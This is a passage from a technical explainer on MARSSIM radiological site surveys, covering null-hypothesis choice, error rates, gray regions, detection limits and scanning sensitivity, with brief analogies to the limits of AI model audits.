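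Surveyors can reduce the problem by using several reference areas, drawing unit boundaries along changes in soil or pavement, or switching to instruments that identify the contaminant. They can also use published studies of background levels, but these may not match conditions at the site. A licensee can also skip the reference area and treat all background as contamination, which makes a clean unit more likely to fail but does not help a contaminated one to pass.

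### When the history is wrong

Crews survey most thoroughly where they expect contamination, so a mistake in the site history can lead to a light survey of a contaminated area. Suppose an unrecorded spill contaminated 30 square meters of a 3,000 square meter field, and the licensee put the field in Class 3. If the crew measures at 20 random points, the chance that at least one falls on the spill is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Scanning may also miss the spill, since the crew may scan as little as a tenth of the field and will probably choose which parts to scan based on the same history. If the field were in Class 1, the crew would scan all of it.

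The statistical test cannot make up for this. If the soil in the spill averaged 50 times the limit and the rest of the field were clean, the field would average only half the limit, and the unit could pass without any statistical error. The reclassification rules help only if somebody finds the contamination, and the low class makes that less likely.

Wrongly calling an area non-impacted is worse, because nobody surveys it. Surveyors might choose it as the reference area. Its contamination would then count as background, and contaminated units nearby would look cleaner than they are.

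Licensees could avoid these errors by treating every area as Class 1, but this would be so expensive on a large site that some reliance on the history is hard to avoid. A 400-hectare site would need 2,000 Class 1 land units. With 15 soil samples per unit, the laboratory would have to analyze 30,000 samples, mostly from land where nobody ever handled radioactive material.

MARSSIM's main safeguard is that every impacted area starts in Class 1. A licensee needs no justification to leave an area there, but needs evidence to move it down, and stronger evidence for Class 3 than for Class 2. Licensees with missing records therefore tend to pay for a fuller survey. The licensee also has to describe its criteria for each class in the survey plan and show in the final report that the areas met them. One aim of the final status survey is to check the classification.

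These rules work well when the licensee knows that its records are incomplete, but they offer less protection when the records look complete and are wrong. The statistical test has an agreed error rate, but the agencies attach no number to the "high degree of confidence" they ask for before an area moves to a lower class. A regulator who doubts a Class 3 survey may therefore learn more by interviewing former employees than by checking the calculations.

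## Choosing the null hypothesis and the acceptable error rates

Before anyone measures a survey unit, the planners choose a null hypothesis, which determines what happens to the unit if the results are inconclusive. Under Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the average residual radioactivity in the unit exceeds the wide-area limit. To get the unit released, the licensee needs data that would be very unlikely if this were true. Otherwise the unit fails, even if it is clean.

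Surveyors can reject a null hypothesis that is true (a Type I error) or keep one that is false (a Type II error). Alpha and beta are the accepted probabilities of these errors. Under Scenario A, a Type I error releases a unit that exceeds the limit, and the people who later live or work there receive the extra dose. A Type II error holds back a unit that meets the limit, and the licensee pays to measure it again or to dig up soil that could have stayed.

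Statisticians conventionally choose the null hypothesis so that the worse mistake is the Type I error, because they fix its probability, alpha, first and keep it small. In the appendices to the 2026 manual, the NRC and its partner agencies apply this convention to contaminated land. They quote EPA guidance that compares a null hypothesis to a defendant presumed innocent in court, but they consider that presumption risky for the environment. They prefer "guilty until proven innocent" because they would rather fail a clean unit than release a contaminated one.

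### Why a poor survey hurts the owner under Scenario A

Suppose the limit for a field is 250 becquerels per kilogram, the true average is 150, and individual measurements have a standard deviation of 100. Assume that the crew tests the average directly, that the error in the measured average follows a bell curve, and that alpha is 5 percent. The field has a 95 percent chance of passing with 11 measurements and a 64 percent chance with four. A field that averages exactly 250 has a 5 percent chance with either number, so taking fewer measurements does not improve the licensee's chances.

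Noisy data have a similar effect. If the standard deviation turns out to be 200, the clean field's chance of passing with 11 measurements falls from 95 percent to about 51 percent. The NRC and the other agencies conclude that the site owner is the one who benefits from a good survey under Scenario A.

However, this incentive applies only to random scatter. A detector that always reads 30 percent too low helps a contaminated unit pass under either scenario.

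### The gray region

A test's power is the chance that it rejects a false null hypothesis, which equals 1 minus beta. Power depends on how far the true concentration is from the limit. If the limit is 250, a crew can easily show that a field averaging 50 is below it, but would need an enormous number of measurements for a field averaging 249. Planners therefore accept larger error rates within the gray region, where a wrong decision does relatively little harm.

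Under Scenario A, the upper bound of the gray region is the wide-area limit. Planners choose the lower bound, which should be a cautious estimate of how much radioactivity remains in the unit. They then design the survey so that a unit at the lower bound has a probability beta of failing.

The lower bound also affects the relative shift:

relative shift = (upper bound − lower bound) ÷ standard deviation

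For the field above, a lower bound of 150 gives a relative shift of (250 − 150) ÷ 100 = 1. Once planners have set alpha and beta, this ratio almost entirely determines how many measurements they need. The NRC and its partners advise aiming for a ratio above 1, because the number of measurements rises steeply below that. They say that raising it above about 3 usually gains little.

The table compares two surveys of the same field, both with alpha and beta at 5 percent. Plotted against concentration, each column of percentages would form a power curve that is high where the soil is clean and drops toward zero as the concentration passes the limit.

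| True average (Bq/kg) | Chance of passing, lower bound 150 (11 measurements) | Chance of passing, lower bound 200 (44 measurements) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 175 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 51% | 95% |
| 225 | 21% | 51% |
| 250 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 275 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

Raising the lower bound from 150 to 200 halves the width of the gray region and quadruples the number of measurements. A field at the limit has the same 5 percent chance of release under both surveys. The larger survey mainly protects the licensee by reducing the chance that a field slightly below the limit fails. MARSSIM's own tests make fewer assumptions about the data and need more measurements than the simplified test used here.

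Whether that protection is worth the cost depends on how clean the field is. Suppose each soil sample costs $300 and failing would mean another $100,000 of digging. The 33 extra samples cost $9,900. If the field really averages 200, they cut the chance of failure from 49 percent to 5 percent, which saves about $44,000 in digging on average. If it averages 100, they save almost nothing, because the field would pass anyway.

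A licensee can also increase the relative shift by reducing the standard deviation, which combines real differences between spots with measurement error. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 80 and the measurement error has one of 60, the total is √(80² + 60²) = 100. A more precise method with an error of 20 would reduce the total to about 82. The NRC and its partners give the example of thorium-230, whose gamma rays are weak and infrequent. Measuring them directly is imprecise, while separating the thorium chemically and counting its alpha particles costs more per sample but may require fewer samples. If planners estimate the standard deviation from precise laboratory data and then use a less precise method in the final survey, the survey will have less power than they planned.

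The draft of Revision 2 also had an appendix on ranked set sampling, in which a cheap measurement guides the choice of samples for an expensive one. The EPA Science Advisory Board doubted that surveyors would often find it useful. In one example, the cheap and expensive measurements ranked all 12 locations identically, with a correlation of 0.998, and the reviewers suspected that the data were made up. They suggested deleting the appendix if the agencies could not fix its problems. The final volume omits it, and Appendix E now covers how measurement precision affects a survey.

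### Where to put the lower bound

The lower bound rests on an estimate made before the final survey, and a licensee can save money on measurements by making that estimate optimistic. A lower bound of 150 requires only 11 measurements, but if the field actually averages 200, it has about an even chance of failing, and under Scenario A the licensee bears the consequences.

Surveyors have often set the lower bound at half the limit by rule of thumb. In the draft, the agencies told them to use site data instead and to fall back on half the limit only when they had none. The EPA Science Advisory Board agreed that the median of earlier measurements is a good choice if those measurements are reasonably informative, but thought a rule of thumb was probably unavoidable where data are scarce. It also noted that surveyors could reduce the number of measurements partway through if the first results were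 far below the limit.

The agencies had not explained why the lower bound of the gray region was half the limit, so the board offered a derivation. Without good data, surveyors may assume that the standard deviation is 30 percent of the limit. A gray region 1.67 standard deviations wide covers about 95 percent of a bell curve on one side. Its width is therefore 1.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5 times the limit, which puts its lower bound at half the limit.

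In the final appendices, the NRC and its partners define the lower bound as a conservative estimate of what remains in the unit, without mentioning one half. But in their worked example, the Specialty Source Manufacturing Company, the planners still set it at 4,150 becquerels per square meter, exactly half the limit of 8,300, and describe this as a conservative estimate based on earlier surveys. The estimated standard deviation was only about 12 percent of the limit, so the relative shift was 4.0 instead of 1.67.

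The estimate turned out not to be conservative. The crew found an average of about 8,400 in the unit, twice the lower bound and slightly above the limit, so the unit failed. The bad estimate did not cause a wrongful release, but it made the licensee far too optimistic about its chances of passing. The board had asked for a good case study to persuade surveyors to use site-specific data, and this example seems unlikely to persuade many of them.

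### When the limit is zero

Some sites have a release criterion of "no added radioactivity" or "indistinguishable from background". Under Scenario A, the upper bound of the gray region would then be zero above background, and the lower bound would have to be below that, which is impossible because soil cannot contain less than zero added radioactivity. The gray region therefore has no width and the relative shift is zero, so no number of measurements is enough.

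The agencies added Scenario B for these sites, though the NRC had already described it in a 1998 draft report. Under Scenario B, a unit passes unless the data show that it exceeds the criterion. The lower bound of the gray region is the action level, here zero above background. The upper bound is the discrimination limit, an amount of added radioactivity that the planners want the survey to detect reliably.

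Alpha and beta therefore trade places. Alpha becomes the chance of failing a clean unit, and beta the chance of releasing a contaminated one.

The EPA Science Advisory Board pointed out that reversing the hypotheses does not by itself make the survey possible. The planners also have to widen the gray region by accepting a discrimination limit above zero. They could instead keep Scenario A and raise its limit to the same figure. The relative shift would be the same, and the two types of error would switch.

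If alpha equals beta and the survey goes as planned, the two scenarios pass and fail the same units. They differ when the survey is worse than planned. Suppose the discrimination limit is 20 becquerels per kilogram above background, and measurements in both the survey unit and the reference area have a standard deviation of 20. To keep both error rates at 5 percent, the crew needs about 22 measurements in each area. The table shows what happens if the crew takes only four in each, again using a simplified test of the averages. The Scenario A rows use a limit of 20.

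| Measurements in each area | Scenario | Clean unit passes | Unit with 20 Bq/kg added passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | A | 95% | 5% |
| 22 | B | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | A | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | B | 95% | 59% |

A survey with only four measurements fails most clean units under Scenario A and releases most contaminated ones under Scenario B. Under Scenario B, a licensee who suspects that a unit is contaminated would therefore have a better chance of getting it released by taking few measurements than by taking many. An AI developer who probes a model for hazardous knowledge, finds none and declares the model clean is relying on the same presumption as Scenario B, that the thing being tested is clean unless the test shows otherwise.

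The choice of null hypothesis also decided the result for the unit that failed at the source factory, because the unit's average was so close to the limit. The planners' statistical test needed a score above 127 to reject the null hypothesis. Under Scenario A, which presumes contamination, the unit scored 99 and failed. Running the same test in reverse, with the limit as the action level, gives 111. That is also too low to reject the null hypothesis, so under Scenario B the same readings would have passed this test.

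### The safeguards for Scenario B

The discrimination limit is the first safeguard, because it commits the licensee in advance to detecting a stated amount of contamination. It protects people only if it is low enough, since a unit contaminated below the limit has a greater than beta chance of being released. Raising the limit makes the survey cheaper, and the NRC and its partners list this as one option when a design exceeds the budget. The board recommended plotting power curves for several numbers of measurements, so that planners and the regulator could see whether an affordable survey would have an unrealistically high discrimination limit.

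A second safeguard, the quantile test, looks for contamination that affects only part of a unit. The main test under Scenario B compares the general level of the readings in the survey unit and the reference area, so a few high readings may hardly affect it. In the quantile test, surveyors combine both sets of readings and count how many of the highest ones come from the survey unit. Suppose there are ten readings from each area, and the five highest all come from the survey unit. If the two areas were alike, this would happen by chance only about 1.6 percent of the time:

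(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.016

If the two tests share an alpha of 5 percent equally, each gets 2.5 percent, so this result would fail the unit. The EPA Science Advisory Board considered the combination a reasonable choice but complained that the draft omitted the quantile test's power. If that power is very low, the test uses half of alpha and gives little protection. The final appendix on power curves covers the two other main tests but not this one.

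The third safeguard is a power check after the survey, which is mandatory under Scenario B. Surveyors recalculate the chance that the survey would have caught a unit at the discrimination limit, using the standard deviation they observed instead of the one they assumed during planning. Suppose the crew takes 22 measurements in each area, as planned, but the standard deviation turns out to be 40 instead of 20. The power is then only about 50 percent, so a pass is weak evidence that the unit is below the discrimination limit.

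Statisticians often warn against calculating power after an experiment, because people tend to base it on the observed effect, which tells them nothing new. The check for Scenario B avoids this problem because it uses the discrimination limit the planners set and takes only the standard deviation from the data.

The board thought the agencies had been too lenient about natural variation in background. In the draft, surveyors first test whether several reference areas have different background levels. If the levels differ, surveyors estimate the standard deviation between the areas and allow the survey unit to exceed background by three times that amount. With a standard deviation of 5 becquerels per kilogram, the allowance would be 15.

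The agencies had justified the factor of three with a mathematical bound that holds for any distribution. By that bound, up to about 10 percent of clean areas could exceed the allowance, but only about 0.13 percent would if background levels follow a bell curve. The board suggested considering a factor of 1.3, which would lower the allowance in the example from 15 to 6.5. About 10 percent of clean areas would then exceed it under the same bell curve. This criticism seems fair, because a criterion of "indistinguishable from background" means little if a licensee can add a substantial amount of radioactivity and still meet it.

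### Who carries the burden of proof

In its 2022 review, the EPA Science Advisory Board supported Scenario B and agreed that surveyors should use it only where Scenario A is infeasible. Scenario A can be infeasible because the limit is close to zero, or because the contaminant also occurs naturally in amounts that vary a lot from place to place. Better instruments may help in the first case but not in the second.

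The reviewers asked the agencies to drop or change wording that made Scenario B sound less desirable, and to retract the presumption that it shifts the burden of proof from the licensee to the regulator. In their view, the licensee still has to use the power check to show that the data strongly support a pass.

The agencies kept the mandatory power check in the final version. In the public draft, NRC's *MARSSIM* (2020), they had warned that a "lazy sampling approach" could get badly cleaned units released, and they softened that phrase to "an inadequate survey". But they also added a passage to this part of the appendix explaining that the regulator benefits from a good survey under Scenario B and should carefully monitor how the licensee designs and carries it out.

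The board is right that a licensee who follows the rules cannot get a unit released with four careless measurements. But the agencies' warning is still sensible. Measuring badly no longer causes the licensee's clean units to fail, and somebody has to make sure the power check uses an honestly estimated standard deviation and a strict enough discrimination limit.

The reversal also confuses people. The board reported that even readers with strong statistical training found parts of the draft extremely challenging at first. The draft mentioned the gray region 45 times but formally defined it only in the glossary. One figure had the Scenario B result backward, labeling a unit as passing when it should have failed. The final appendix omits that figure.

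### Who sets alpha and beta

Planners choose the error rates during the seven-step data quality objectives process. They state the problem, identify the decision, list the information they need, set the boundaries of the study, write a decision rule, set limits on errors and design the survey. The NRC and the other agencies make the decision-maker responsible for the limits on errors. They expect the planning team to name that person or body in the first step and to try several values of alpha and beta before choosing. The regulator also has to accept the values.

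Under Scenario A, the regulator has most reason to care about alpha and can leave much of the choice of beta to the licensee, who pays for those errors, but under Scenario B the regulator has to watch beta. For a fixed number of measurements, lowering one error rate raises the other. If the planners of the field above reduce alpha from 5 to 1 percent but keep the 11 measurements, the chance that a field averaging 150 passes falls from 95 to about 84 percent.

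At the source factory, the planners set both rates at 5 percent for the Class 1 concrete but reduced alpha to 2.5 percent everywhere else, where they expected less contamination. They probably chose the stricter rate there because a low alpha is easy to achieve when the readings should be far below the limit.

The NRC and its partner agencies do not prescribe a single value for alpha. Under the linear no-threshold model, a unit 10 percent over the limit carries only 10 percent more risk than one at the limit. The agencies therefore accept a fairly high error rate at the limit if the rate falls quickly above it. In the field example, the chance of release falls from 5 percent for a unit at the limit to 0.7 percent for one 10 percent over it. If the harm began suddenly at some threshold, a wrong decision there could be much more serious, and the agencies would want a low alpha.

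They also let planners consider how cautious the concentration limit already is. If a simple screening model greatly overestimates the dose, a somewhat higher chance of exceeding the resulting limit may be acceptable. They also see little point in reducing the error rates below the uncertainty in the dose estimate when a substance is very expensive to measure.

The licensee's costs can rise much more abruptly. For example, removing slightly more soil may be cheap until the crew reaches a foundation, and then become very expensive. A licensee facing such a jump has good reason to pay for enough samples to keep the chance of failing a clean unit low. If crews have already cleaned the unit far below the limit, the licensee can accept a higher beta and take fewer samples.

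If the resulting survey is too expensive, the planners can accept higher error rates, clean the unit further, redraw its boundaries or look for a cheaper way to measure. The NRC and its partners want all seven steps finished before data collection begins. Otherwise, a licensee whose unit failed at an alpha of 5 percent could argue that 10 percent would have been reasonable.

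## Showing that the instruments could have detected a violation

The error rates in a survey plan assume that the readings rise when the contamination does. A detector with a dead battery finds nothing, and neither does a working one if the contamination is too weak for it to detect. If the limit for a floor is 8,300 becquerels per square meter and the crew's detector cannot pick up anything below 20,000, the crew would report "nothing detected" for both a clean floor and a floor at twice the limit. The report is evidence only if the crew also states the lowest level of contamination its method would have detected. An auditor who finds no hazardous knowledge in an AI model likewise has to state how much the audit would have detected.

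Surveyors state the sensitivity of a measurement method as its minimum detectable concentration (MDC), the smallest concentration that the method will detect with a stated probability, usually 95 percent. They calculate it before the survey, while they can still choose a better instrument.

### The critical level and the detection limit

The calculation goes back to a 1968 paper by the chemist Lloyd Currie, who distinguished two quantities that people tend to confuse: the reading above which a surveyor reports contamination, and the amount of contamination needed to produce such a reading reliably.

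Suppose a crew counts for one minute on a surface and for one minute on clean material of the same kind, and subtracts the second count from the first. Radioactive counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean. If clean material gives B counts on average and the surface is clean too, each count has a variance of B. The variances of independent counts add up even when the crew subtracts one from the other, so the difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2B). On a bell curve, 5 percent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. This gives the critical level:

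L_C = 1.645 × √(2B) ≈ 2.33√B

The crew treats any net count above L_C as contamination, and will be wrong about 5 percent of clean surfaces.

A surface that adds exactly L_C counts on average would exceed the critical level only about half the time. The detection limit, L_D, is the higher average that exceeds it 95 percent of the time. Contamination adds randomness of its own, so the variance of the net count is now 2B + L_D, and

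L_D = L_C + 1.645 × √(2B + L_D)

Subtracting L_C from both sides and squaring removes the root. Because L_C² equals 1.645² × 2B, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

L_D = 1.645² + 2L_C ≈ 2.71 + 4.65√B

Surveyors now use 3 instead of 2.71 because the bell curve is a poor approximation when counts are very low. With no background, a single count would reveal contamination, and a surface that averages 3 counts gives at least one about 95 percent of the time.

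In the public draft of Revision 2, EPA (2021) kept both error rates in these formulas at 5 percent so that people can compare instruments. These rates are separate from the alpha and beta that planners choose for a survey unit.

### From counts to a concentration

To turn the detection limit into a concentration, surveyors multiply it by a conversion factor:

MDC = C × (3 + 4.65√B), where C = 1 ÷ (efficiency × counting time × probe area)

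EPA's worked example uses a small Geiger counter with a probe area of 15 square centimeters, or 0.0015 square meters. The counter registers 20 percent of the decays beneath it and records 40 counts in a minute on clean material. The factor C is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 60 × 0.0015), or about 55.6 becquerels per square meter for each count. The critical level is 2.33 × √40, or about 15 counts above background, so the crew treats any total above 55 counts as contamination. The detection limit is about 32 counts above background, which makes the MDC 1,800 becquerels per square meter.

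A net reading of 20 counts from this instrument corresponds to about 1,100 becquerels per square meter. That is below the MDC, but the reading still counts as a detection because it is above the critical level. The MDC is the concentration the method can reliably detect, and surveyors should not use it to throw out lower readings.

Longer counts lower the MDC, though slowly. With ten minutes on the surface and ten on clean material, it falls from 1,800 to about 530 becquerels per square meter. A larger probe helps more if the contamination covers the whole area under it. On that assumption, EPA lists a beta detector of 600 square centimeters that reaches 250 in one minute. If all the contamination were in a spot of 15 square centimeters, the large detector would need about 10,000 becquerels per square meter there to detect it, over five times as much as the small one.

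EPA's *Frequent Questions* points out that an MDC applies only if the measurement conditions match those under which the crew measured the background. If the crew moves the Geiger counter above to a brick wall with a background of 90 counts a minute, its MDC rises to about 2,600. A coat of paint that halves the counter's efficiency would double the MDC. EPA therefore advises planners to assume a background at the high end of what they expect, but warns that an overly pessimistic MDC can make a survey impractical.

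The agency also discourages crews from recording weak results as "less than 1,800". Net counts of 12 and −12 would then get the same entry, even though the average of many such readings may show contamination that no single reading does. Crews should record the actual result, even if it is negative, along with its uncertainty.

### Scanning with a moving detector

A fixed measurement covers only the patch under the probe. To search the surface between these measurements, a surveyor sweeps a detector over it and listens to the clicks. The surveyor moves the probe steadily until the clicks seem to quicken, then holds it still for a few seconds to decide whether to investigate.

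The observation interval is the time the detector spends over a contaminated spot. It depends on the scan speed and the sizes of the probe and the spot, and is typically one or two seconds. Planners don't know the spot's size in advance, so they have to assume one.

The contamination has to stand out from the background during that interval. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise, measures this difference as d′, the number of standard deviations between the average count with contamination and the average without it. A surveyor who wants to catch 95 percent of contaminated spots and stop by mistake at only 5 percent of clean ones needs a d′ of 3.28. But a mistaken stop takes only a few seconds, so EPA's examples allow them at 60 percent of clean spots in the first stage, which lowers the required d′ to 1.38.

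The smallest detectable number of extra counts is d′√b, where b is the average number of background counts in the interval. In the first stage, d′ is 1.38. With a background of 1,500 counts a minute and an interval of one second, b is 25, so the surveyor needs 1.38 × 5 = 6.9 extra counts, or 414 a minute. In the second stage, the surveyor pauses for four seconds and accepts a false-alarm rate of only 20 percent, which requires a d′ of 2.48 and gives 372 extra counts a minute. Planners use the higher figure, which here is the 414 from the first stage.

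These figures describe an ideal observer, a theoretical listener who makes the best possible use of every click. To allow for a real person, planners divide by the square root of the surveyor efficiency, p:

scan MDC = minimum detectable count rate ÷ (√p × efficiency × probe area)

EPA applies this to technetium-99 on concrete, with a probe of 126 square centimeters, a background of 300 counts a minute and a two-second interval. The ideal observer needs about 130 counts a minute above background. With p at 0.5 and an overall detection efficiency of 19 percent, the scan MDC is about 1,250 becquerels per square meter.

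The same detector, held still for a minute, has an MDC of about 570. The scan's MDC is higher mainly because the scan counts for two seconds instead of 60. The detectable count rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the counting time, so the shorter count raises it more than fivefold. The lenient first stage offsets much of this loss. If the surveyor were allowed to stop by mistake at only 5 percent of clean spots, the scan MDC would be about 3,000.

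In soil, the result also depends on how much gamma radiation from a buried patch reaches the detector. EPA's example assumes a patch of cesium-137 about 56 centimeters across and 15 centimeters deep. A surveyor moving a small sodium iodide crystal at half a meter per second is over the patch for about one second. With a background of 4,000 counts a minute, the surveyor needs an extra 960 counts a minute to detect the patch, which corresponds to about 390 becquerels per kilogram. The table gives EPA's figures for two sizes of crystal.

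| Contaminant in soil | Scan MDC, smaller crystal (Bq/kg) | Scan MDC, larger crystal (Bq/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Radium-226, with its decay products | 167 | 104 |
| Cobalt-60 | 215 | 126 |
| Cesium-137 | 385 | 237 |
| Americium-241 | 1,650 | 1,170 |
| Thorium-230 | 111,000 | 78,400 |

If the wide-area limit for cesium-137 is 250 becquerels per kilogram, as in the earlier field example, the smaller crystal's scan MDC is about 1.5 times the limit. A surveyor using that crystal would miss more than 5 percent of patches exactly at the limit. The hot-spot limit for a patch of that size determines whether this matters and whether the crew needs a denser measurement grid.

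Alpha radiation needs a different calculation. Many alpha detectors register less than one background count a minute, so a single count is reason enough to stop the probe. Suppose the contamination under the probe produces an average of one count per second and the probe takes 1.67 seconds to pass over it. The chance of at least one count is 1 − e^(−1.67), or about 81 percent. After that count, the surveyor waits long enough to have a 90 percent chance of another, here 2.3 seconds.

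### How well people listen

The surveyor efficiency, p, comes from laboratory studies in which surveyors listened to simulated sources against simulated backgrounds. The experimenters compared the surveyors with the ideal observer and estimated p at between 0.5 and 0.75. EPA recommends using 0.5. At that efficiency, a surveyor needs 1.41 times as many extra counts as the ideal observer, and does about as well as an ideal observer who listens for half as long.

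Choosing a surveyor efficiency of 0.5, the low end of the range, adds only a little caution, because it raises the scan MDC by just 22 percent compared with an efficiency of 0.75. The volunteers also worked under controlled conditions, while EPA lists fatigue, noise, training and experience among the factors that affect a surveyor in the field. If these factors reduced the efficiency to 0.25, the true scan MDC would be 41 percent higher than planned.

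EPA warns that a surveyor who thinks contamination is very unlikely, as in a Class 3 area, may need a relatively large signal before deciding that it is there. This makes a wrong site history more dangerous, because the crew also listens less attentively in an area it has wrongly put in a low class.

Licensees can test their own surveyors. A supervisor prepares a source that gives the count rate expected at the chosen concentration, then moves the detector over it at different speeds to find a speed at which surveyors still notice the source. After the survey, the crew can compare the planned scan MDC with the contamination it found when investigating suspicious spots. If it never found anything weaker than three times the scan MDC, the planned figure was probably too optimistic.

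### Scanning without a listener

Many crews now mount detectors on carts or vehicles, record a count and a position every second or two, and have an analyst examine the data afterward. The usual scan MDC may not apply to such a survey, because nobody pauses over a suspicious spot. NRC's *Minimum Detectable Concentration for Continuously Collected Data*, a new section for the agency's technical report on detection limits, calls the traditional approach scanning "with vigilance" and sets out a separate method for continuously collected data.

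When nobody is listening to the detector, each recorded reading has to be judged by itself. The relevant time is then the interval between recordings, which someone sets on the instrument and which need not match the time spent over a spot. Longer intervals collect more counts and give steadier readings, but they average a small contaminated spot together with the clean ground around it. Some instruments also respond too slowly, and the NRC notes that a reading may fall short of its full value if the detector spends less than two to four seconds over the contamination.

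False alarms are also a bigger problem for an analyst, who cannot send a crew back to 60 percent of a clean field. A listening surveyor should stop about 95 percent of the time for the cesium patch described earlier, which adds 960 counts a minute to a background of 4,000. If an analyst sets the threshold so that only 5 percent of one-second readings on clean ground are flagged, the patch has about a 61 percent chance of being flagged when one recording exactly covers the pass over it, and about a 46 percent chance when the pass is split evenly between two recordings. Even at this stricter setting, an hour of scanning clean ground would produce about 180 false alarms.

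An analyst has some advantages over a listener, however. The recordings do not depend on anyone's attention, a regulator can examine them later, and the analyst can compare each reading with its neighbors. In the simplest of several methods the NRC describes, the analyst subtracts from each reading the average of two others, taken the same number of steps before and after it. This removes gradual changes in background, for example where clay gives way to gravel, but raises the standard deviation by 22 percent because the neighbors are noisy too. Averaging five readings on each side reduces that increase to 5 percent. The comparison distance has to suit the expected contamination, because the subtraction would largely cancel the signal from a patch wide enough to include the neighbors.

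The formulas also assume that background readings are independent and follow a bell curve, which is often untrue at real sites. The NRC suggests checking the detection limit with a bootstrap. The analyst draws new sets of readings at random from the original background data, typically 1,000 times or more, and recalculates the limit each time to see how much it varies. The agency also wants crews to collect the background data at a steady speed, without pausing at high readings, because pauses would bias the data.

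### Measuring as well as detecting

A method that can detect contamination may still measure it too imprecisely to compare it reliably with a limit. For EPA's Geiger counter, a result at the detection limit of 32 counts has a standard deviation of √(2 × 40 + 32), or about 11 counts, which is a third of the result.

Under Revision 2, planners therefore write measurement quality objectives, the standards a method must meet before a crew uses it. For detection, the NRC and its partner agencies recommend in the final appendices an MDC below half the release criterion. Another objective sets the required measurement uncertainty, the largest standard deviation the planners will accept at a stated concentration, usually the limit. Planners can also express this requirement as a minimum quantifiable concentration, the lowest level the method can measure to within, say, 10 percent.

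By that standard, the Geiger counter's minimum quantifiable concentration for a one-minute count is about 8,500 becquerels per square meter, almost five times its MDC. With a limit of 8,300, like the source factory's, the counter would easily meet the detection objective but narrowly miss the uncertainty objective. A two-minute count would reduce the uncertainty from counting to about 7 percent.

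Counting longer reduces only random error. If the efficiency figure is itself uncertain by 10 percent, the total uncertainty of the two-minute count is √(7² + 10²), or about 12 percent, and the method misses its objective again. Systematic errors like this one shift every reading in the same direction. They often come from calibrating a detector on a smooth metal source and then using it on rough concrete. When no better estimate is available, EPA repeats Currie's suggestion to allow 16 percent for systematic error, made up of 10 for calibration, 5 for the baseline and 1 for blank measurements.

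Crews check both kinds of error during the survey. They repeat about 5 percent of the measurements to see how much the results scatter, and measure materials of known activity to see whether the results are consistently high or low. A measurement of at least one of these materials should accompany the data for each survey unit.

In the final appendices, the agencies give an example of a crew that switches to a less precise method after planning. The planners expect a standard deviation of 1.7, and the crew takes 14 measurements in each of two areas, but the final survey has a standard deviation of 2.9. The chance of passing at the concentration the crew found falls to about 67 percent. To restore the planned 90 percent, the crew would need 34 measurements in each area.

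### When a scan can replace fixed measurements

Most surveys use scanning to find the hot spots, and fixed measurements or soil samples to establish the average. If a scanning system can do both, Revision 2 lets the licensee use thousands of logged readings in place of the fixed measurements.

In the draft, EPA set the conditions. The scan MDC should be less than half the wide-area limit, and the system has to meet the uncertainty objective at that limit. The crew probably also has to send some samples to a laboratory to show that the scan gives the right concentrations at this particular site. EPA strongly recommends recording the position of each reading, and has crews typically scan 5 percent of the area twice. In Class 2 and 3 units, this formula sets the share of the surface to scan, with a minimum of 10 percent:

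share scanned = (10 − relative shift) ÷ 10

A relative shift of 1 requires 90 percent, and a relative shift of 4 requires 60.

The detection condition rules out many hand-held soil scans. If the limit for cesium-137 is 250 becquerels per kilogram, the scan MDC must be below half of that, or 125, and the larger crystal reaches only 237. The source factory's less sensitive scanner would also have failed, because its MDC was 6,000 becquerels per square meter and half the limit was 4,150. Licensees can lower the MDC by moving more slowly or using larger detectors, so a cart with several big crystals has a better chance of qualifying.

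### Radionuclides that field instruments barely register

Tritium and nickel-63 emit beta particles so weak that they hardly reach a detector. Iron-55 and iodine-125 give off only low-energy photons. Alpha particles are energetic but travel a very short distance, and a film of dust, oil or paint can stop them. In the table above, thorium-230 in soil has a scan MDC more than 600 times that of radium-226, so a crew could scan a field heavily contaminated with thorium-230 and hear nothing unusual.

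Sometimes crews can avoid the problem by measuring a different type of radiation. For uranium-238 on concrete, EPA suggests that a beta detector may give better data than an alpha detector, because thin layers of dirt absorb far fewer of the beta particles. Crews can also wipe the surface with filter paper and measure what comes off. But the amount picked up depends on the paper, the surface and the substance, so a wipe test is better at showing that loose contamination exists than at measuring it.

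Surveyors may also measure one radionuclide as a surrogate for another, as with cesium-137 for strontium-90 in the earlier example. The instruments then have to be more sensitive, because the cesium limit falls from 250 to 136 becquerels per kilogram. The larger crystal's scan MDC of 237 is just below the original limit but well above the reduced one, so the crew would have to rely more on laboratory samples.

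Ranked set sampling reduces the number of laboratory analyses. A crew picks three random spots, ranks them with a cheap field reading and sends the laboratory soil from the lowest-ranked spot. It then sends soil from the middle spot of a second set of three and the highest of a third, and repeats the cycle until it has enough samples. This spreads the samples over low, middle and high concentrations, so their average is more reliable than the average of the same number of purely random samples. If the concentrations follow a bell curve and the ranking is perfect, the crew needs about half as many analyses for the same reliability.

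Unlike a wrong surrogate ratio, a poor ranking makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it. At worst, the crew wastes the field readings and gets an average no more precise than random samples would give. But without an appendix to cite, a licensee using the method will have to justify the design to the regulator.

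## Deciding how many measurements to take and running the test

Once planners have chosen the gray region, the error rates and the instruments, they can calculate how many measurements each survey unit needs. The formula depends on which of two statistical tests they will run. The Sign test uses only whether each reading is above or below the wide-area limit. The Wilcoxon Rank Sum test ranks the readings from the survey unit and a reference area together, and uses only those ranks.

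Surveyors use the Sign test where they need no reference area, usually because the contaminant does not occur in background and the instrument can identify it. Elsewhere they use the Wilcoxon test. At the source factory, the planners therefore chose the Sign test for the lawn and the Wilcoxon test for the building.

### The Sign test

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) describes how its survey-planning software runs the test. Under Scenario A, the software subtracts each reading from the limit, discards differences of zero and counts the positive differences, each of which means a reading below the limit. If this count exceeds a critical value, the surveyor rejects the null hypothesis and the unit passes. Under Scenario B, the software counts the readings above the limit instead.

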